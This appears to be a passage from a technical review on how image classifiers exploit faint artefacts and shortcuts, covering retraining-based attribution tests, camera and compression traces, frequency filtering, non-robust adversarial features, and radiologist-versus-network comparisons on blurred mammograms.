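Rong and colleagues address this by making the filling hard to recognise. They replace each missing pixel with a weighted average of its four direct neighbours (1/6 each) and four diagonal ones (1/12 each), and add a little noise. With a fixed fill colour, ranking eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first gave a result unrelated to ranking them by removing the least important first (a rank correlation of −0.01). With the new filling and retraining, the correlation was 0.61.

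A better way to fill in removed pixels doesn't solve every problem with these tests. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) processed attribution maps in ways that cannot add information about the network, and the maps' scores often improved. They traced this to a bias towards blurry masks, and found the same pattern in Rong and colleagues' version of the test.

### Why a filtered image can look blank

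A high-pass filter removes a picture's average brightness and leaves small positive and negative values around zero, for example from −2 to 2. Screens display values from 0 to 255, so a program that displays the filtered values directly shows black. If the program first adds a mid-grey of 128, the values run from 126 to 130 and the picture looks plain grey.

Training programs commonly change the pixel values before the network receives them, subtracting the average of the training images and dividing by their standard deviation. If the filtered images have a standard deviation of 1 grey level and ordinary photographs have one of 60, this step stretches the filtered images sixty times more, so both kinds reach the network with the same spread of values. Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, normalise this way, with a separate average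 and standard deviation for each filtered version of their training set. They also test fog as a distortion, and plot its frequencies on a logarithmic scale because its fine components would not show up on a linear one.

Saving the filtered image can destroy the pattern. If the values run from −0.4 to 0.4 and the program rounds them to whole grey levels, every pixel becomes zero and the image is blank. But if the image also has noise of several grey levels, the noise pushes some pixels over the rounding threshold and not others, and the pattern survives in averages over many pixels. Looking at the picture on a screen doesn't show which of these has happened. Stretching the contrast of the saved file first is a better check, though it won't reveal a pattern hidden by noise.

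### Unfamiliar images and what retraining cures

When pictures are degraded at test time, accuracy can fall because information is lost or because the pictures are unfamiliar. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) separated these causes on ImageNet in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They used ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture, and replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each picture with the average colour.

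A network trained on intact pictures fell from 76.68 per cent accuracy to 0.5 per cent when tested on pictures with 90 per cent of their pixels replaced. Networks trained from scratch on pictures degraded this way reached 63.53 per cent, averaged over five runs. Training on degraded pictures thus recovered about 63 of the 76 points lost, so missing information can explain at most about 13 of them.

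Hooker and colleagues developed this procedure, remove and retrain, to judge attribution methods. If a method has found the important pixels, removing them should lower a retrained network's accuracy more than removing random ones. Several popular methods did no better than random choice.

They also checked the procedure on artificial data where they knew the right answer. Each example has 16 features:

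x = a·z/10 + d·η + ε/10

The label depends only on whether z is above zero. Only the first four entries of a are non-zero, so only four of the sixteen features contain z. All sixteen share a disturbance, η, and each has its own noise, ε. Hooker and colleagues removed the twelve features without z first. A linear model that they did not retrain lost accuracy quickly, while retrained models lost none until the informative features were removed. Hooker and colleagues conclude that only retraining correctly shows the twelve to be unimportant.

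That conclusion is right about the task but not about the original model, which did depend on the twelve features. Because η affects all the features together, the best linear formula gives those twelve non-zero weights to estimate η and subtract it from the other four. Retraining produced a different model, which cancels η using only the four remaining features.

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied the errors a network makes without retraining. They removed 16×16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet pictures. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black, and its predictions shifted towards a few classes such as maze and crossword puzzle. The predictions changed quickly even when they removed the least relevant patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of the new predictions had little to do with what the picture showed. They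 call this effect missingness bias.

They compared it with a vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and processes each as a separate item, or token, labelled with its position. It can leave out the tokens of removed patches, so no fill colour is needed. The transformer kept its original answer even with large parts of the picture removed, and when its answer changed, the new one was usually related to the old. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives more examples of this contrast.

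Missingness bias also makes explanations of a network's answers less reliable. LIME, a popular explanation method, covers different regions of a picture to find which ones affect the answer. When Jain and colleagues ran it on ResNet-50 with eight different fill colours, the explanations agreed with one another hardly more than random ones would.

Training with half of the patches removed at random made ResNet-50 much steadier and hardly changed the transformer. But retraining also lets a network learn whatever the degradation adds. Rong and colleagues' experiment with bare masks shows that a retrained network can connect the outline of a black patch with a class, which a network trained on intact pictures has had no opportunity to do. Dropping tokens doesn't prevent this, because the positions of the remaining tokens still reveal the outline.

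### Camera and compression traces

The surest way to test whether an operation removes an artefact is to try it on images where the artefact is known. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) looked for traces of image processing and of cameras in 47 encoders, which are pretrained networks that turn an image into a list of features. They kept each encoder fixed and trained a linear classifier on its features.

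To test for processing traces, the researchers made their own altered versions of ImageNet pictures. With the best encoders, many of them trained to match pictures with captions, the classifier identified the JPEG setting, or the amount of sharpening or resizing, more than 80 per cent of the time. Guessing would be right 17 per cent of the time for the six JPEG settings and 33 per cent for the three levels of sharpening or resizing.

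To test for camera traces, Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with their camera data. Photographers use some cameras more for some subjects, so a classifier might guess the camera from the scene. To prevent this, the researchers covered the central 95 per cent of each picture, leaving a frame about three pixels thick on a picture 224 pixels wide. Enough of the camera's trace remained in this frame for all the encoders trained on captions to identify the manufacturer more than 20 per cent of the time, and some more than 30 per cent, against 11 per cent for guessing.

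In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that encoders pick up these traces because they help predict the labels in the training data. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

To test this, they planted an artefact in ImageNet. They combined 11 JPEG quality levels, from 75 to 95, with two ways of storing colour, which gave 22 settings, and assigned one setting at random to each of the 1,000 classes. They then recompressed every training picture. With probability p a picture got its class's setting, and otherwise a random one. At p = 0 the compression reveals nothing about the class, and at p = 100 per cent every picture in a class has the same setting. They trained a ResNet-50 on each version and took three kinds of measurement:

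- Metadata prediction is the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicts the JPEG setting, camera make or similar property from the network's features.
- Semantic prediction is the accuracy with which a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares a picture's features with those of labelled pictures, names the object.
- Distraction is the change in that accuracy when the processing favours the wrong answer. In one condition, the labelled pictures of the correct class share the test picture's processing and all others have a different one. In the other condition, this is reversed. The gap in accuracy between the two is the distraction score.

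The test for distraction by camera type uses 730 pairs of photographs, each showing the same scene taken with a smartphone and with an older digital camera. Given one photograph as a query, the network has to find its partner. The score is the change in the network's success when the wrong candidates come from the same type of camera as the query instead of the other type.

At p = 0, the JPEG setting could barely be predicted from the features, and less well than from those of a network trained on the original ImageNet. Both metadata prediction and distraction rose with p. Object recognition accuracy on ordinary test images hardly changed at low p but dropped clearly at high p. On test images recompressed by the same rule as the training set, accuracy rose instead, so a random split would have made the shortcut look like an improvement.

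Tying JPEG compression to the classes also made the networks more sensitive to resizing, camera make and aperture, although none of these had been tied to the classes. The networks seem to have learned to use faint pixel-level patterns in general. Tying resizing to the classes instead gave similar results.

Stojnić and colleagues could not assign cameras to existing photographs, so they studied camera traces by selecting photographs to vary how strongly topic and camera settings were associated. From about 40 million captioned web images with camera data, they drew three sets of 6.4 million. They sorted the captions into 6,238 topics and measured the association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). It was 0.166 in the first set, 0.255 in the second, which was a random sample, and 0.396 in the third. Networks trained on the set with the strongest association were consistently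 the most distracted by camera differences, and those trained on the set with the weakest tended to be the least distracted. Results for metadata prediction were less clear. Selecting photographs also changes which topics appear with which cameras and how often each topic occurs, so this is weaker evidence than the JPEG experiment.

They also tried to reduce this sensitivity by randomly blurring training pictures, which discourages a network from relying on whatever the blur removes. Gaussian blur clearly reduced sensitivity to processing traces but had little effect on sensitivity to camera traces. This suggests that much of what distinguishes cameras survives blurring. Adding random colour changes and conversion to greyscale reduced both kinds of sensitivity, which fits the idea that part of a camera's trace lies in colour and tone.

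The results for ResNet-50 trained on the original ImageNet show how large the changes were:

| Measure | Guessing | Standard training | With blur, colour changes and greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the JPEG setting (%) | 16.7 | 37.3 | 30.7 |
| Predicting the amount of resizing (%) | 33.3 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Predicting the camera make (%) | 11.1 | 23.8 | 21.4 |
| Distraction by JPEG setting (points) | – | 2.7 | 1.4 |
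| Distraction by resizing (points) | – | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Distraction by camera type (points) | – | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| Naming the object (%) | 0.1 | 78.2 | 77.3 |

Distraction by camera type fell by more than half, although the camera make could still be predicted from the features almost as well as before. The information about the camera remained but interfered less with recognising objects.

### Local and spread-out artefacts

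Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, added two kinds of artefact to chest X-rays with and without a collapsed lung. One was a small square, to represent a hospital tag or medical device. The other was random noise across the whole image, to represent the effect of a scanner. The noise was so faint that they had to amplify it in their illustration to make it visible.

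They then compared the share of collapsed lungs that a network detected when the artefact agreed with the diagnosis with the share it detected when the artefact contradicted it. A gap of 0 between the two shares means the artefact makes no difference, and a gap of 1 means it alone determines whether the network detects a collapsed lung. In the training data of the networks below, the artefact agreed with the diagnosis 95 per cent of the time.

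| Training method | Noise | Square in a fixed place | Square in a random place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Blanking out random regions | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Swapping in patches from other images | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.14 |

Swapping patches greatly weakened the shortcut when the artefact was a square, but had no effect when it was noise, because any patch of an image contains some of the noise. Boland and colleagues did better by training a second network on a small clean set and using it to guide the first. This reduced the gap for noise to 0.37, still well above the gaps of 0.09 and 0.05 for the squares.

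The noise may not be purely fine-grained either. Its values ranged from 0 to 0.15. If they were added to pixels on the usual scale from 0 to 1, they also brightened each image by 0.075 on average, or about 19 of 255 grey levels. Blurring would smooth out the grain but leave the brightening almost unchanged.

### Low resolution can strengthen a coarse shortcut

In some tasks the meaningful pattern is fine-grained and the suspected artefact is coarse. Şirin and colleagues studied several of these, such as recognising types of ground, fabrics, and tissue seen under a microscope. They used the discrete cosine transform to express each picture as a sum of cosine waves of different frequencies. The lowest-frequency component is the picture's average colour. They removed one component at a time from the test pictures and counted the resulting loss of accuracy as that component's contribution.

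The lowest component contributed more as resolution fell:

| Task | 224 by 224 pixels | 112 by 112 | 56 by 56 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 types of ground | 28% | 41% | 47% |
| 14 types of colorectal tissue | 24% | 33% | 35% |

Şirin and colleagues explain that shrinking a picture discards its high-frequency components and so concentrates the information in the low ones. This complicates retraining a network on small images to find out which cues a full-resolution network uses, because the retrained network may depend far more on average colour than the full-resolution one does.

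The contributions were measured by degrading only the test pictures, so they could partly reflect how much a picture without its average colour differs from the training pictures. Şirin and colleagues got separate evidence by retraining the networks. When they removed the lowest component from both the training and the test pictures of ground, accuracy rose from 69.0 to 76.0 per cent, averaged over six training set-ups. The networks trained on the full pictures had relied on average colour at the expense of textures that predict the answer better.

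They attribute the low-frequency components to background features such as shading and camera effects. That is plausible, but they didn't trace the colour differences to particular cameras or lighting. Coarse colour is also useful in some tasks. On galaxies and satellite images, networks also depended heavily on low frequencies, but removing them lowered accuracy by about one point.

The texture networks did almost as well on slightly blurred pictures as on sharp ones, but fog, which mainly changes the coarse components, cut accuracy by up to 70 per cent. The networks did well on blurred pictures because they relied on coarse cues in tasks where the classes differ in fine texture.

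### Which artefacts each operation can be trusted to remove

Blur reliably suppresses fine, regular traces. A Gaussian blur with standard deviation σ multiplies the contrast of a wave that repeats every p pixels by exp(−2π²σ²/p²). With σ = 4 pixels, a pattern that repeats every 8 pixels, the width of a JPEG compression block, keeps 0.7 per cent of its contrast, while shading that repeats every 100 pixels keeps 97 per cent.

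Downsampling does not reliably remove the information in local markers. Suppose a metal token covers 20 by 20 pixels in the corner of a 320 by 320 X-ray and is 100 grey levels brighter than its surroundings. After averaging down to 4 by 4, the corner pixel covers 6,400 original pixels, and the token raises it by 100 × 400/6,400 = 6.25 levels. The token is no longer recognisable, but a classifier can still use the brighter corner. Covering the token before shrinking the image would work better, as long as the cover has the same position and shape in every image.

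Adding noise is the least effective way to remove differences in exposure. In the example of two classes one grey level apart, adding noise with a standard deviation of 100 to every pixel would make the pictures unreadable to people. But if the program doesn't clip the values, the AUC of the whole-image average falls only from 0.638 to 0.635, because the noise cancels out over 50,176 pixels.

| Operation | Artefacts it removes well | Artefacts it can leave | What it can add |
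|---|---|---|---|
| Blur or low-pass filtering | Compression blocks and sensor grain much finer than the blur | Exposure, colour cast, shading, large markers | Softness unlike the training images |
| High-pass filtering | Overall brightness, slow shading | Sharpening, compression, grain, edges of markers | Ripples near edges if the cut-off is abrupt |
| Downsampling by averaging | Traces much finer than a new pixel | Exposure, colour cast, a trace of local markers | Weak aliasing |
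| Downsampling by keeping single pixels | None reliably | Nearly all kinds | Strong aliasing |
| Pixellation | The same as downsampling by averaging | The same as downsampling by averaging | Block edges |
| Added noise | Faint local traces | Exposure and colour cast | Grain unlike the training images |
| Masking | Markers inside the masked region | Anything spread across the image | An outline that can reveal the class |

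None of these operations reliably removes every trace of a camera or scanner, because the device can affect grain, sharpness, brightness and colour. For example, blurring an image enough to hide the grain doesn't remove the colour, and a high-pass filter that removes the overall colour leaves the grain.

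## Predictive patterns that people cannot see

An adversarial example is an image altered so slightly that people see no difference, but the model's answer changes. A network that reacts to changes this small can also react to equally faint patterns already in an image. If those patterns predict the label, the network may succeed on a degraded image in which a person sees nothing.

### How faint contributions add up

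A linear classifier shows the effect in its simplest form. It multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose the image has n pixels, the weights all have the same size, and their squares add up to 1. Each weight is then either +1/√n or −1/√n. An attacker who may change each pixel by at most ε raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers the others. Each pixel adds ε/√n to the score, so the total shift is

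n × ε/√n = ε√n

For a 224 by 224 image, √n is 224, so an attack that changes every pixel by one grey level (ε = 1) moves the score by 224. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 grey levels is twenty times as strong in each pixel, but it moves the score by only about 20, an eleventh as much, because the random changes mostly cancel.

The calculation is the same if the pattern comes from the dataset. Suppose the positive and negative weights alternate like the squares of a chessboard, and class A images contain this pattern at a strength of 0.1 grey levels while class B images do not. The average scores of the two classes then differ by 22.4. With the same noise, d is 22.4/20 = 1.12 and the AUC is 0.79. At 0.2 grey levels, the AUC is 0.94. Differences in overall brightness between images limited the AUC in the example of two classes one grey level apart, but they don't affect the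 score here because the weights sum to zero.

This pattern is a non-robust feature. An attacker can reverse the 0.1-level version by changing a fifth of the pixels in each class A image by one grey level.

For small changes to an image, a deep network's score behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixels, where each pixel's weight is the slope of the score with respect to that pixel. *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, an essay on adversarial examples, points out that an attacker can work out how to change the image with the same calculus that people use to train the network.

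Training can give a faint pattern a large weight if the pattern is consistent. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) analyses two classes whose measurements x are normally distributed with means μ and −μ and a shared covariance Σ. The best classifier chooses the class by the sign of xᵀΣ⁻¹μ. If the measurements are independent, this rule weights each one in proportion to the difference between its class means divided by its variance. Suppose the classes differ by 10 units in contrast, with a standard deviation of 40, and by 0.5 units in the strength of a faint pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The faint pattern then gets 320 times as much weight per unit as contrast.

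Whether a faint pattern survives degradation depends on its scale. Averaging a 224 by 224 image down to 4 by 4 cancels the chessboard pattern, because every new pixel covers as many raised pixels as lowered ones, but a faint pattern of sixteen large squares survives. With only sixteen pixels, a one-level pattern shifts the score by 4 instead of 224, but averaging also reduces the noise from 20 to 0.36, so the shift is still eleven times the noise.

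### Training on labels that look wrong

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if some correlation remains after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

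A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second.

To test whether networks can learn from patterns invisible to people alone, researchers built training sets whose labels look wrong to people. They took a picture, say of a dog, and chose a different target class, say "cat". They changed the pixels slightly until an ordinary trained network classified the picture as a cat, then stored it with the label "cat", although people still see a dog. They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with correct labels.

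In one version, the researchers chose each target class at random, so the visible object had almost no connection with the label. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as labeling every dog "cat". A network that learned visible shapes from this second set would classify real dogs as cats.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | Accuracy on a reduced version of ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
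| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Altered pictures, random target class | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Altered pictures, fixed target class | 43.7 | 64.4 |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 gives 10 per cent accuracy. The fixed-rule result is more convincing than the random-target result, although its accuracy is lower. With random targets, the changes can leak a little visible information about the target class, and Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that gained a small amount of accuracy from this leak. With a fixed rule, the visible content points to the wrong class, so it can only lower the score.

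The experiment shows that a network can learn to recognise ordinary photographs from patterns too faint for people to notice. It doesn't show how much an ordinary network relies on these patterns when the visible object is also informative, or that every adversarial example uses such a pattern. Ilyas and colleagues mention adversarial examples, built by another researcher, from which a new network learns nothing useful.

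### Fine detail in convolutional networks

Filtering experiments show where in the frequency range these cues lie. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, made two filtered versions of CIFAR-10 in which people could still recognise the objects. One kept only frequencies up to 11 cycles per image. The other deleted a random tenth of all frequencies, using the same selection for every picture. They trained 200-layer convolutional networks on each version and measured the errors on all of them:

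| Training pictures | Error on intact pictures (%) | Error on low-pass pictures (%) | Error with random frequencies deleted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Low-pass | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Random frequencies deleted | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three kinds | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Low-pass filtering, which hardly bothers people, more than quadrupled the error of the network trained on intact pictures. Little of this increase came from lost information, since a network trained on low-pass pictures misclassified only 7.1 per cent of them. Jo and Bengio conclude that networks tend to learn surface statistics instead of abstract concepts. They suspect that training on all three kinds of picture only makes a network tolerate those particular filters. The results also fit a milder reading, in which the network does recognise shapes but makes more errors on filtered pictures because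 they differ from those it was trained on.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, split CIFAR-10 pictures into a coarse and a fine part. They show eight test pictures in which people would find the coarse part almost identical to the original and the fine part barely visible. The network classified the fine part correctly and the coarse part wrongly. These examples were selected, so they show that such cases exist but not that they are common.

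New networks were then trained on only the coarse or only the fine parts of the pictures and tested on intact pictures. With the split at 12 cycles per image, the network trained on coarse parts got 75.2 per cent of the test pictures right. The network trained on fine parts got 98.0 per cent of its training pictures right but only 10.0 per cent of the test pictures, the same as guessing.

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) found that networks can use fine detail to classify new pictures when those pictures are filtered in the same way as the training pictures. Networks reached more than 50 per cent accuracy on high-pass ImageNet pictures in which people see almost nothing, where guessing gives 0.1 per cent. Wang and colleagues used CIFAR-10 pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide, and tested networks trained on fine detail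 on intact pictures, in which the much stronger coarse structure may drown out what the networks have learned.

Yin and colleagues also measured sensitivity directly by adding one wave at a time to test pictures, with the same total strength at every frequency. Ordinary networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with added noise or adversarial examples made networks much less sensitive to high frequencies and somewhat more sensitive to the lowest. Attacks on ordinary networks consisted mainly of high frequencies, while attacks on adversarially trained networks shifted towards low ones.

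For these convolutional networks, faint cues explain success on high-pass pictures better than success on blurred or tiny ones, because blurring removes most of the detail that makes up those cues. But frequency is only a rough guide. When Yin and colleagues trained a network on noise with the same frequency content as fog, its accuracy in the heaviest fog fell from 74 to 46 per cent.

High frequencies aren't the whole source of adversarial vulnerability either. Wang and colleagues smoothed the first-layer filters of a trained network to make it respond less to fine detail. This raised its accuracy under a strong attack from 0.3 to 8.6 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 85.6 to 63.1 per cent. An adversarially trained network reached 40.3 per cent under the same attack and 70.7 per cent on clean pictures.

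### Newer architectures

The experiments above date from 2017 to 2019 and used convolutional networks, so their results may not carry over to vision transformers. *Beyond Compression* (2026) cites earlier work arguing that self-attention, the operation by which a transformer combines its image patches, acts as a low-pass filter, weakening fine detail from layer to layer. Consistent with this, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, found that adversarial examples worked through middle and high frequencies in convolutional networks but through low and middle frequencies in transformers. Blurring may therefore leave more of a transformer's faint cues in place.

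How much a medical imaging network relies on high frequencies varies with the dataset as well as the architecture. *Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* (2026) removed high frequencies from the internal features of networks that outline structures in medical images. On ISIC, a collection of skin images, performance fell by 0.6 per cent for a transformer, 9.4 per cent for a convolutional network and 10.3 per cent for a state-space model, which processes the image as a sequence. On another collection, the convolutional network's performance fell the most. The paper tested only one network of each kind, so this is weak evidence about architectures in general.

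Networks don't always rely on fine detail more than coarse cues. Şirin and colleagues found that average colour and shading dominated in texture tasks. Small vision transformers behaved similarly, and large pretrained models such as DINOv3 and CLIP can also depend on low-frequency shortcuts. The team also trained networks on everyday photographs with four kinds of background and tested them on a fifth. Deleting the lowest frequencies improved accuracy by 8 per cent in one such test and 4 per cent in another. Researchers have to test a current model on a particular task to find out which frequencies it uses for that task.

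### Confident answers from a few pixels

Besides faint patterns, a classifier can also find strong evidence for a class in parts of an image where people see nothing relevant. Carter and colleagues call this "overinterpretation." Every pixel left in the image keeps its original value, whereas an adversarial example contains an added pattern.

One way to find a small set of predictive pixels is to start from the whole picture and repeatedly mask the pixel whose removal lowers the network's confidence least. Networks classified CIFAR-10 pictures about as accurately from the 5 per cent of pixels that this method kept as from the whole picture, and their confidence was 1 to 4 percentage points higher on average. Four people who saw only the remaining pixels of 100 pictures named the right class 19.2 per cent of the time, compared with about 94 per cent for whole pictures in earlier work.

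On ImageNet, the network needed on average only 9 per cent of an image's pixels to reach 90 per cent confidence. These pixels were often near the border, away from the object. For a pizza, they followed the edge of the plate and the table, and for a traffic light, they were in the sky.

The search for these pixels resembles an adversarial attack, because a program tries many changes to a picture and keeps those that favour one answer. The result therefore shows which pixels are enough for the network to give that answer, not which ones it normally uses. Retraining networks on the remaining pixels showed that they still predict the class.

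Carter and colleagues found two partial remedies. Averaging the outputs of several networks and randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels during training and testing each increased the number of pixels needed for a confident answer. For one network, deleting pixels lowered accuracy on clean pictures from 92.5 to 91.0 per cent but raised it on corrupted ones from 69.4 to 75.5 per cent.

### Are these patterns real features?

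Ilyas and colleagues hold that non-robust features are real properties of the data. A classifier can use an invisible texture as readily as a visible ear if both predict the class equally well. This also explains why an attack designed for one network often fools another, since both have learned similar patterns from similar data. When the researchers trained five types of network on the fixed-rule pictures, the types that learned most from the pictures were also those the original attacks fooled most often.

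Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, object that this tests the patterns only in networks that learn from labels. Even an arbitrary mark becomes useful to such a network if someone stamps it on every picture of one class. They argue that a truly useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels.

They made one set of pictures containing mainly robust features and another containing mainly non-robust ones. On each set they trained networks with labels and with three methods that don't use labels: matching altered copies of a picture, filling in masked patches, and removing added noise. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's features and divided its accuracy by the accuracy obtained from ordinary pictures. The lowest ratio across the four methods was:

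| Pictures | Robust features | Non-robust features |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.791 | 0.307 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.672 | 0.134 |

The non-robust Tiny-ImageNet pictures scored 0.645 when training used labels, but only 0.141 with the noise-removal method. Attacks also transferred well between architectures trained with labels, but poorly between training methods. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to a training method.

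The results show that these patterns are less widely useful than visible ones, but calling a pattern "real" because it passes this test overstates what the test measures. A network that learns by filling in missing patches gains little from a pattern that barely changes any pixel, even if the pattern predicts the class perfectly. Conversely, all four methods might learn a large hospital marker in the corner of an X-ray, even though the marker is an artefact. Researchers therefore still need to find out what caused a pattern, whether or not it transfers across training methods.

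A third explanation places much of the vulnerability in the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that networks represent more features than they have units, so that the features must share directions and interfere with one another. Suppose an attacker activates m other features by small amounts δᵢ, and each overlaps with the target feature by εᵢ. The target then changes by

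δ₁ε₁ + δ₂ε₂ + … + δₘεₘ

Each term is negligible, but an attacker can give them all the same sign so they add up, as with the pixels of the linear classifier. In small artificial networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, more sharing of units between features made the networks easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the sharing. For a real image network, Gorton and Lewis could only estimate the amount of sharing indirectly and could not change it to observe the effect.

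If they are right, an attack can work through a combination of features that never occurs in natural pictures. A network's vulnerability to attack would then be weak evidence of whether it relied on faint natural patterns in a degradation test. But this explanation of a degradation result requires only that a network trained with labels can learn such patterns, which none of the three accounts contradicts.

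### Faint signals and faint artefacts

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, accepts that patterns people cannot recognise may be useful for predicting labels in real data, and calls for a theory of artefacts in deep learning. Whether a pattern is an artefact depends on what produced it, while people's ability to see it depends on their eyesight and the pattern's strength.

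Detecting AI-generated pictures shows the difference between a signal and an artefact. Şirin and colleagues describe this task as finding subtle, low-level differences between real and generated pictures of the same objects. A faint texture left by the generator is a signal, because the label indicates whether a generator was used. If the real photographs were stored as JPEG files and the generated ones without compression, the compression traces would be an artefact, even if they were just as faint and predicted the label just as well.

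A 2026 study from Case Western Reserve University found both kinds of cue in models for one laboratory task. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* reports that the researchers trained two networks to estimate the proportions of two crystal phases in a titanium alloy from X-ray diffraction images. Both networks had first learned from everyday photographs, and one had also learned from simulated diffraction images. They then trained on the same 250 real images and reached similar accuracy.

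Robustness tests and attention maps revealed a difference between the networks that ordinary accuracy had not shown. The first network relied on background texture and pixel noise, while the second relied on the Bragg reflections, the bright features that the crystal structure produces.

### Checks for reliance on faint patterns

Three changes to a degradation test can show whether a faint pattern might explain the result. For the first two, the experimenter should retrain the network on the changed images, so that unfamiliarity alone doesn't lower the score.

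| Check | If the score falls to chance | If the score holds |
|---|---|---|
| Add faint noise after the degradation | The cue was weak even when summed over all the pixels | The cue is strong, or faint but spread over many pixels |
| Round pixel values more coarsely | The cue was probably smaller than a rounding step | The cue is larger than a step, or noise or shading carried it through the rounding |
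| Repeat with an adversarially trained model | Small changes can probably reverse the cue, provided the model still does well on intact images | Some cue withstands changes of the size used in training |

Experimenters have to add the noise after degrading the image, because shrinking averages away any noise added before it. For example, the faint pattern of sixteen large squares, one grey level strong, gives an almost perfect AUC at 4 by 4 pixels. Noise with a standard deviation of 5 hardly affects that AUC when added to the full-size image, but lowers it to 0.71 when added to the sixteen final pixels.

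This check is weak on large images because the noise averages out, as it does with differences in exposure. In the chessboard example, noise with a standard deviation of 5 lowers the AUC only from 0.79 to 0.78, and with a standard deviation of 100 the AUC is still 0.56.

Rounding removes small differences best when images are smooth and nearly noise-free. If a flat area has the value 101.0 in one class and 101.4 in the other, rounding to the nearest multiple of 8 turns both into 104 and the difference disappears. Noise can prevent this loss, both here and when a program saves a filtered image in whole grey levels. Noise with a standard deviation of half a rounding step is enough to preserve small differences in the average almost exactly. Gradual shading can have a similar effect, because a small difference in value slightly shifts the line where the rounded value changes.

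Adversarial training discourages reliance on faint patterns more directly. If the attacks used in training can change each pixel by up to 8 grey levels, the model cannot gain from a pattern one level strong, because the attacker can always reverse it. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes an experiment by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo which suggests that such models respond to cues closer to those people use. Changes designed to alter the models' answers also altered the answers of people who saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size did not.

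However, adversarial training doesn't rule out every cue that looks meaningless. Carter and colleagues found overinterpretation in an adversarially trained network too. Adversarial training can also make a model discard a valid cue. If a disease brightens tissue by one grey level, a model trained against 8-level attacks will ignore that difference, just as it ignores a scanner's exposure setting.

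## Comparing models and people on the same degraded images

Testing people and a model on the same degraded images can show whether they depend on the same cues. Suppose a filter removes all detail finer than 1 millimetre from a set of scans. If doctors still diagnose the scans as well as before but a model does worse, the model depended on fine detail that the doctors didn't need, so they were using different cues.

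We learn less from the comparison when both the model and people get worse, because they may have lost the same cue or two different cues of similar size. Even when only the model gets worse, it may have depended on the fine detail because blurred scans are unfamiliar to it, not because it used that detail as evidence of disease. A good comparison therefore also includes a network retrained on blurred scans.

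### Radiologists and networks on blurred mammograms

*Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis* (Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2022) compared radiologists with networks that detect breast cancer. Ten radiologists were given the same 720 screening exams, each with at least four X-ray images, and asked whether each breast contained a malignant lesion. Of the 1,440 breasts, 62 had one.

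The exams came at nine filter strengths, one of which was no filtering. The filter multiplies the contrast at each frequency D by

exp(−D²/(2D₀²))

where D₀ is the cut-off. At the cut-off itself, 61 per cent of the contrast remains. Makino and colleagues express the strength as a wavelength on the breast, from 0.17 to 4 millimetres. At 4 millimetres, a pattern that repeats every 2 millimetres keeps 14 per cent of its contrast, and one that repeats every millimetre keeps 0.03 per cent.

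Each radiologist read each exam only once, at a randomly chosen degradation strength, because someone who has seen an exam at one strength may remember it at another. This left most combinations of exam and strength without an answer. Five trained networks judged every exam at every strength.

To fill the gaps, and to separate the filter's effect from differences between readers and between exams, the team fitted a statistical model to the answers:

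ŷ ~ Bernoulli(σ(b_g + μₙ + γ_sg + ν_rg))

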